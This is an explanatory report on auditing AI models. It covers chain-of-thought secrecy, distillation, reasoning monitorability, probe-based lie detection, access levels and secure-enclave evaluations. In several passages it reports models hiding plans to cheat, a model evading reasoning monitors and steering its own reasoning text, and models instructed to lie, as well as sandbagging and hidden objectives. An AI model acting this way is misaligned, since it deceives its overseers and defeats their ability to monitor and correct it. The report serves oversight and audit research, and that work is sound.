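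Capture is harder to prevent, because a reviewer whom the lender chooses and pays may lose the contract if she fails too many letters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They accept, however, that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by a company aren't yet feasible.

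A captured reviewer could be worse than no reviewer, since her approval makes a false explanation more believable. Requiring her to publish her test and failure threshold, but not her test cases, would let other specialists see whether she had made the test too easy.

### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To a user, this text looks like an explanation of the answer. Developers also scan it for signs of misconduct, but a rival who obtains it can use it to train a copy of the model. It is therefore the hardest case for anyone who wants both explanation and secrecy.

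In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason in text before answering, and showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains the decision. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating the user. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train it to follow company policy or please users in its reasoning. OpenAI also didn't want users to see the unfiltered result. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

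Later research by OpenAI supports the concern about training. Models' reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat on a task, but when developers trained directly on the reasoning text, models could learn to hide these plans and keep cheating.

This is a good reason not to train on the text but a weak reason to hide it, because a company can show users the text without training on it. Perhaps customers who read the text would press the company to make it more presentable. Apart from that possibility, the reasons for secrecy are OpenAI's reluctance to show unfiltered text and competition. On the day of the release, Willison (2024) objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see, which he considered a big step backwards as a software developer.

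OpenAI partly relented in February 2025, when it began showing users of a later model, o3-mini, a fuller account of the model's reasoning. Mezha.Media (2025) reported that this was still not the raw text.

### Copying a model from its reasoning

Distillation is training one model on the output of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a company distills a rival's model without permission, this is a form of model extraction, and American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of it.

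The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* recounts OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek over its reasoning model R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also quotes a letter OpenAI sent to a congressional committee that month, claiming that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning text to more elaborate methods. If so, hiding the reasoning text only partly protects a model.

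Attempts to extract the text continued anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in the first week of July 2026. The operation peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the operation, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. It didn't report a success rate. Moonshot had denied in July that it used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

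Independent evidence of distillation is suggestive but incomplete. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have since fixed the weakness. The researchers also gave several models the first few words of such reasoning and compared how each continued it. For some prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not show this similarity to Claude Opus. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

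China has publicly rejected the American claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could also be accused of training on other people's work, including pirated books. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development.

Whether or not these accusations are justified, an owner needs to know how much the reasoning text adds to what a rival can already learn from the answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment designed to measure this. OpenAI started each run from the same "student", a model that had already completed its initial training. One version learned from what users normally see, and another also had the exact reasoning text. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks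 to block model distillation*, reports that students with the exact text outperformed those trained on summaries in coding and defensive security. The result is plausible, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the text hidden.

OpenAI's concern is about security as well as business. A student model can learn the original model's skill at finding security flaws without its safeguards, and the student's owner could then use it for attacks that the original would have refused to assist.

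### Who can read the reasoning now

By autumn 2026, access to the reasoning text of OpenAI's models depended heavily on who was asking:

| Reader | What the reader could see |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text on two of its three days of testing, but no reasoning text from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
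| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning text in its own tests, and summaries through the interface that customers use |
| OpenAI | All of the reasoning text, which it also scans with automated monitors |

When a user relies on a summary, the summary may not match the reasoning text, and the reasoning text may not match what the model computed. Only someone with the raw text can check the summary against it. Summaries can also be missing altogether, as up to 80% were in the UK institute's long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring that depends on them.

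Raw text has already helped outside investigators. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the investigation would have been greatly hampered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

O'Shei argues that customers also need the text, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who runs agents unsupervised, but OpenAI can't easily give customers the text without also giving it to rivals, since anyone can become a customer. Giving it to a few vetted reviewers carries far less of this risk, so the danger of distillation is a poor reason to refuse them.

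### How faithful is reasoning text?

OpenAI tests reasoning text much as the reviewer tested the lender's letter. It adds something to a question, such as a hint, and checks whether the answer changes. A second model then reads the reasoning text and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In other tests, the second model has to work out which steps the first model took, or whether it cheated on a programming task.

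The score has to penalise both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and answers alone. GPT-6 Astra scored worse on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning text, mainly because it wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. When it wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared.

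A few problems remained even in long texts. In Patient Opinion, a set of health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning text gave what looked like an independent justification. The lender's letter had the same fault, since it gave income as the reason and left out the address. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so people who read only the answers were better informed than before.

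The reasoning text is also less trustworthy if the model can write whatever it is told to. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In a separate test by the UK institute, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but it still answered the question correctly.

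OpenAI had been more optimistic in an earlier post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It saw the lack of control as good because a model that can't control its reasoning text is less able to disguise it.

Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, working this way, Astra could solve competition maths problems of about 30.9 minutes' difficulty half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training. When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, even a reviewer with full access would have no reasoning text to read.

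When it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and could evade reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. It also reported seeing no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. However, the hint tests and similar tests didn't instruct the model to evade monitoring, so unusual prompting can't explain its lower scores on them.

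The news was uncomfortable for OpenAI because, as Gizmodo recalls, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that called reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. A reported change in Astra's architecture, which lets a model do more of its processing without writing it down, also alarmed some safety experts. Fortune (2026) reports that they feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its text, but hasn't yet found out what did.

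Publishing the reasoning text would not solve this problem, because readers still couldn't see reasoning the model never wrote down. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations and training it to confess. It also promised in September not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well outside training.

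*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. OpenAI had also made the model's hidden reasoning much harder to steal. In its own simulated attacks, the average success rate at extracting that reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A reviewer who had tested the reasoning text in September would have had to repeat the work for the new model.

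## How much access an audit needs

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Companies resist giving more because deeper access exposes more of what they want to keep secret, so a regulator who asks for deeper access needs to know what she could learn from it.

One argument for deeper access is that an auditor who can only test inputs may try too few to find a fault. Suppose the lender's application form has 20 yes-or-no boxes, and its network wrongly approves anyone who ticks one particular combination. An auditor who tries 10,000 of the roughly one million (2^20) combinations at random has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. A language model accepts far more possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box results depend on how the evaluator prompts the model. They also cite Casper and colleagues' finding that black-box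 methods are unreliable at detecting hidden triggers and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training).

Deeper access also allows better methods. With gradients, an auditor can find which small change to an input would move the output most, and search in that direction instead of at random. If she can retrain the model or alter its activations, she may bring out behaviour that none of her prompts would have triggered.

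Experiments with planted faults only partly support this. The teams that found a model's hidden objective had its weights and training data, and retraining was the best method against sandbagging. But the best tools in AuditBench didn't use the models' internals. These experiments didn't vary access while holding the auditor's other resources fixed, so they can't show how much an auditor could have achieved with more queries instead of deeper access.

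### Varying access, data and compute together

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published experiments that separate the effects of access, data and compute. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that they train on cases where they know the right answer. They vary which of the audited model's internals the probe can read (access), how many of the model's answers it receives (data) and how many parameters it has (compute). They train it 64 times for every combination and test it on cases left out of its training.

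Access increases in steps, each including everything before it. The probe first receives only the model's final answer, then the numerical score behind the answer, and then the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting near the output.

Goyal and colleagues then draw curves, each joining the combinations of queries and access that give equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "1,000 queries and no hidden layers" and "100 queries and one hidden layer", an auditor can ask for 900 more queries when the owner refuses to show her the layer. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

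The experiments test probes without access to the model's weights or training data and without retraining the model, so they leave out much of what white-box access usually includes. The measure of compute covers only the tiny probe, not the much larger amount needed to run or retrain a language model. A better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources, so each result is a minimum for what an audit could achieve with them.

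### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

One task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and A is that person's group. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards a wide gap and others towards a narrow one. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

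The gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who has enough answers doesn't need to know how the model produced them. If she counts approvals among 50 applications from men and 50 from women, her estimate of the lender's gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 of each, it will be off by about one point.

A regulator who suspects discrimination should negotiate to query the lender's model before asking for its weights. Queries still carry a risk for the lender, because 10,000 answers are far more than anyone needs to copy a simple scoring formula, so a regulator who collects that many instead of the weights can still leak the model.

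Counting answers is also useless if the lender falsifies them. Suppose the regulator submits an applicant who earns $4,000, and the network refuses the applicant. The lender instead reports the network's answer for a similar applicant who earns $6,000, so the regulator sees an approval.

In their second task, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to catch this kind of deception. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. If two falsified answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe ranks three of the four falsified-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect detector gives 1.

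When the probe saw only the yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries or parameters it had. An approval looks the same for every applicant, so the probe could have caught the lie only by learning to predict the model's answers. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing.

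Those gains raise the average to roughly 0.69, which is still poor for a detector. But the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing even with full access. Adding queries improved results up to about 100 per model.

The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input. If the network computed that layer from an income of $6,000, the layer's values will be a poor match for an application that states $4,000.

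The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer substituted a similar input that had the opposite prediction but about the same confidence. In a cruder version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, regardless of confidence. Such inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where scores are near zero, so an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the score alone.

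A regulator who holds the weights can check more simply, by running the application through the model herself and comparing her result with the lender's. This works only if the lender has given her the model it actually uses.

The classifiers in both tasks have five inputs and only 865 parameters. With a much larger model, an approval alone should tell an auditor just as little, but the gains from access to each hidden layer may be quite different.

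### Lies told by language models

The third task used four real language models with public weights, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Llama, for instance, said that Bishkek was not a city but a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

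The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe sees | 100 labelled replies | 3,000 labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, close to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe using 100 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one using 3,000 replies and no hidden layers scored 0.90. The best audits needed both replies and hidden layers. The probe that scored 0.90 also used word probabilities, which are grey-box information, so the fair score for black-box access is 0.86. Larger probes added at most 0.035.

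The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For Mistral, 1,000 replies without hidden layers gave 0.86 and 100 replies with one hidden layer gave 0.85, so about 900 extra replies could replace the layer. For Qwen, 3,000 replies without hidden layers gave only 0.88, while 100 replies with one layer gave 0.98. A rule that requires the right amount of access for one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

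The experiment probably understates what a black-box auditor could do. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, so it couldn't look anything up, whereas a person could use an atlas to confirm that Bishkek is a city. Access to internals is more valuable when the auditor can't independently check the answer, such as when a model describes its own abilities.

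Access to the hidden layers may also have given the probes an unfair advantage, because the models' input included the instruction to deceive, which could have left traces in their activations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly have learned to recognise that instruction, in which case some of the increase from 0.90 to 0.98 has little to do with detecting lies.

The trained probes were tested on three kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked a wrong answer to such a question. In the third, it described its own character as the opposite of what it normally claimed. For probes trained with full access on 3,000 replies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

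For some new lies, more access made the probes worse. When Llama picked wrong answers, the AUROC fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, which is about the same as guessing. Mistral showed a similar decline. More training data could also hurt. With full access, the average AUROC on new lies fell from 0.70 with 300 training replies to 0.67 with 3,000. The probes had presumably become better at recognising one kind of lie and worse at recognising the others.

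More access did help detect other lies. For Qwen's false denials of knowledge, it raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87. But an honest model often says it knows the answer, so part of the task is distinguishing claims of knowledge from denials. Among replies that denied knowledge, the AUROC with full access was only 0.62, a rough figure because only 47 of those replies were honest.

### When more queries can replace access

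Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose of an audit. This would also give an auditor and a company more to negotiate over. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical of such trades because, they say, one aspect of access doesn't appear to substitute for another. They give the example of a hidden trigger, which is very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator with the full training data.

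The two groups disagree less than it seems. Charnock and colleagues consider time and information about the model as well as access, and they accept that better access can partly make up for a short evaluation. The experiments suggest that queries can replace access when the model's answers contain the information the auditor wants, as they do for a fairness gap. More queries don't help when the answer alone doesn't contain that information, as with a careful falsification.

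Casper and colleagues were therefore right about audits that have to detect deception, at least when the auditor sees only the model's answers. Their claim is too broad if it covers every audit, because a regulator can rigorously measure a fairness gap without access to the model's internals.

### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice. To make it specific, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, for evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

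At AL1, the evaluator can query the model before release and read its reasoning text. She can switch off its safety filters and use a "helpful-only" version that the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The company tells her which sensitive topics the training data covers and how the filters work. She has at least 20 business days. The main secrets at risk are the detection rules and the model's dangerous abilities. A malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

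AL2 adds word probabilities, control over how the model chooses its words, and the ability to retrain it on the evaluator's own data. Probabilities can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 3% of the time, an evaluator who sees only answers needs about 1,000 of them to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. With probabilities, she can read the rate directly.

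The scores a language model gives to every possible next word can also reveal the model's size. Its last step computes them from a fixed number of internal values, say 8,000. However many words there are, the scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, so someone who collects enough of them can work out that number. If an evaluator retrains the model, the data used for retraining also needs to be kept secret, because it may show others how to remove the model's safeguards.

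AL3 gives the evaluator access to the model's activations and gradients and lets her retrain it towards any goal she chooses. She also gets a detailed breakdown of the training data, full reports of the company's own tests, and the prompts it uses to train its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results. It also carries the greatest risk, since she might reconstruct parts of the model from its gradients, and the prompts would help anyone trying to get past the safeguards.

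The results on lie detection suggest a level between AL2 and AL3. Most of the benefit came from a single hidden layer, and the list for AL2 doesn't include hidden layers. The probes didn't need the whole layer. For Llama and Qwen, Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's 8,192 activations over each reply and compressed them into 256 numbers. A company could send an evaluator only those 256 numbers. They would probably reveal much less than full activations and gradients, though the experiments didn't measure how much.

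In practice, outside evaluators have had less access than even the lowest level calls for. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly achievable and think companies can manage the risks with technical and legal safeguards. They base this judgement on how other industries handle auditors and don't estimate how often evaluators leak what they learn.

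### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can fully understand one model and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, most of which could occur at the lender. The lender might show the regulator its model for consumer loans but use a different one for mortgages. It might leave the weights unchanged after the audit but raise the pass mark from 15 to 18. It might also guard its application website well but keep the weights on a poorly protected server.

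They therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gains | Secrets newly at risk | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers, scores and reasoning text from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Reasoning text, an outline of the safeguards | Deliberate concealment |
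| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems, test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Past incidents, safety decisions, part of the training data | Undisclosed training, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, all the training data, continuous monitoring | Weights, training data, internal messages about safety | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
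| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware | The layout and equipment of data centres | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. At AAL-2, she repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one in use, but she still assumes that nobody is deceiving her. Only the two highest levels, which aren't feasible yet, address deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries might need AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement, for example between the United States and China.

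They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year, but the six-day outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face that summer fell well short of AAL-2.

The two scales grant different access at their lowest levels. Brundage and colleagues give the auditor the model's numerical scores at the lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues withhold word probabilities, which are computed from those scores, until AL2. A company that advertises a "level 1" audit should therefore say which scale it means. Casper co-authored both papers, so their shared call for more than black-box access isn't independent support for his earlier claim.

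If a company refuses access that an audit needs and has no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This seems fair only if the auditor asked for no more access than the audit's question required.

### Matching access to the question

The table lists the least access that would probably be enough to answer some common audit questions. "Measured" means that an experiment supports the entry, and "judgement" means that it rests on argument or expert opinion. The judgement about hidden triggers comes from Charnock and colleagues, and those in the last three rows come from Brundage and colleagues.

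| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Yes-or-no answers to thousands of queries, if the answers are honest | Measured on small artificial classifiers; the number of queries is a statistical estimate |
| Is the reason in a refusal letter false? | Permission to run the frozen model on invented applicants | Judgement |
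| Did the owner report the model's real answer? | The score behind the answer for crude falsification; hidden layers as well for careful falsification | Measured on small artificial classifiers |
| Is a language model telling a familiar kind of lie? | One hidden layer and about 100 labelled replies | Measured on four language models |
| Is it telling a new kind of lie? | None of the levels tested was reliable | Measured on four language models |
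| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to retrain it | Measured on five models by Taylor and colleagues |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Weights and training data | Measured on one model, with four teams |
| Does it contain a hidden trigger? | White-box access, which may still miss it | Judgement |
| Is the audited model the one in use? | AAL-2 | Judgement |
| Has the company hidden a major training run? | AAL-3 | Judgement |
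| Has it hidden a small one? | AAL-4 | Judgement |

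## Ways to audit a model while its weights stay secret

An auditor who needs to examine a model's hidden layers or retrain it can do so without taking a copy of the weights. She can run her tests where the weights are already stored, or on a machine that neither side can look into. But her tests need to stay secret too, because the model's owner could prepare for them if it saw them.

### Mutual privacy

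Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as a clash between two pairs of sets. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to know. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round: the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

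P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

so that each needs something the other wants to hide.

The lender's weights can belong to both P_M and R_E. The other overlap is less obvious, because the lender has no real need to read the regulator's tests. But it wants to know that she is running only the tests they agreed on and isn't copying the model, and the simplest way to find out is to watch her queries, which contain the tests.

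Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show what can happen when a company knows how its product will be tested. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls at all other times. Volkswagen needed software to detect the test because other people had the cars. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it could cheat with much less effort.

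Most outside evaluators send their tests to a developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but an evaluator may be unable to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

Tests can also leak by accident. A 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence of test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

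When tests are secret, other specialists can't judge their quality, and the developer's engineers can't help the evaluators. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known how they were working. Bucknall and colleagues accept both points, but suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators and that evaluators with more access would need less help.

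Some tests don't need to be secret. A regulator can publish her method for measuring a fairness gap in a lender's model if she uses thousands of applicants generated at random on the day of the test, because the lender gains little from knowing the method in advance.

### Approved questions and supervised rooms

The cheapest technique is a research interface, which lets outsiders analyse data they never see. The French video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023 with PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion loaded records of how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video onto a secure server. It gave the researchers invented data in the same format so that they could write and test their code. The researchers then submitted the code and explained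 that they wanted to learn whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not favour such videos disproportionately.

The model stays where it is, so its size doesn't matter. Beers and Toner also report that the arrangement avoided a long legal review. However, the result is reliable only if the records are complete and accurate, and a lender that wanted to hide something could leave out some of its refusals before loading the data. It would also see every question in advance and could reject any it didn't want answered.

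Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal private information when combined. Suppose the lender reveals that ten borrowers earn $40,000 on average, and later that nine of them earn $38,000 on average. The ten earn $400,000 in total and the nine earn $342,000, so the tenth earns $58,000. The lender therefore has to consider each question together with all the earlier ones, or add noise to the answers.

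An auditor can do more on the owner's premises. In a clean room, she works on computers with no outside connection, and the owner checks what she takes away. She can read activations, retrain a copy of the model and follow up whatever looks odd without waiting for approval. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". That now looks too pessimistic, at least for short visits. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI in 2026, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

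On-site auditing protects the weights fairly well but the tests poorly, because the auditor types her test questions into the owner's computers. She also has to trust the owner's staff to open the right model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the tests. But the owner would have to give up some control, and both sides would depend on the intermediary's honesty.

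### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave replaces the intermediary with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read.

The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a new temporary key, so an operator who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

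Encryption would be useless if the program inside the enclave sent the weights to the regulator. Both sides therefore need to know which program is running, and they find out through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one.
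2. The chip signs the hashes, together with a random number that the regulator has just sent. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
3. The lender and the regulator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
4. If everything matches, the lender sends its weights and the regulator sends her tests, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
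5. The enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

A matching hash shows that the software is the agreed version, but not what the software does. Someone has to read the source code to find that out, then rebuild the program from it. If the rebuilt program has the same hash, the enclave is running the code they read.

The owner may want to hide some of its code, since the way it runs a model can be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include only operations that can't send data out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers. Neither side can see how the other's hidden code combines these operations, but both know the code can't leak their secrets.

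Attestation doesn't show that the model is any good, and it leaves both sides dependent on the chipmaker. According to Trask and colleagues, the chipmaker and the company that operates the computer would have to collude to break the protection. But Bicakci (2026) points out in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that the chip's built-in software may contain undisclosed flaws, and that an operator can still observe clues such as timing and power use. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal to run safety tests inside enclaves, also acknowledges the dependence on hardware suppliers.

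Enclaves are already fast enough for real language models. Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead of under 5%, citing a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the processors. Bicakci advises measuring the overhead for each use, because it varies with factors such as text length.

Memory is the tighter limit. The standard version of NVIDIA's widely used H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. It can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, a common format, and somewhat fewer in practice because activations also need space. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ran several models on a 94-gigabyte version, including one with 8 billion parameters. Trask and colleagues say that the most advanced models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 standard H100s.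 The links between the processors also need protection, which Trask and colleagues list as their next step.

### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem such evaluations address to an exam a student has seen in advance.

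The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic had already tried this idea in 2024, when they used PySyft and an enclave to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five questions from a public biology dataset. Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once everything was set up. The trial involved no real secrets, and the secrecy was incomplete because Anthropic could read the institute's code and the institute could see the model's architecture.

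In the new pilot, two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing.

| Participant | What it brought | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it | The evaluators' prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests | The weights |
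| Singapore's institute | Its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore | The weights |

MLCommons took its prompts from its AILuminate safety test's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them.

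The evaluators sent prompts and read responses without examining the model's internals, so this was a black-box test in Casper and colleagues' terms. They could have done the same through Google's ordinary service, but Google could then have read the exchange. An enclave could also run a lie-detecting probe on one hidden layer and release only its score, but Trask and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

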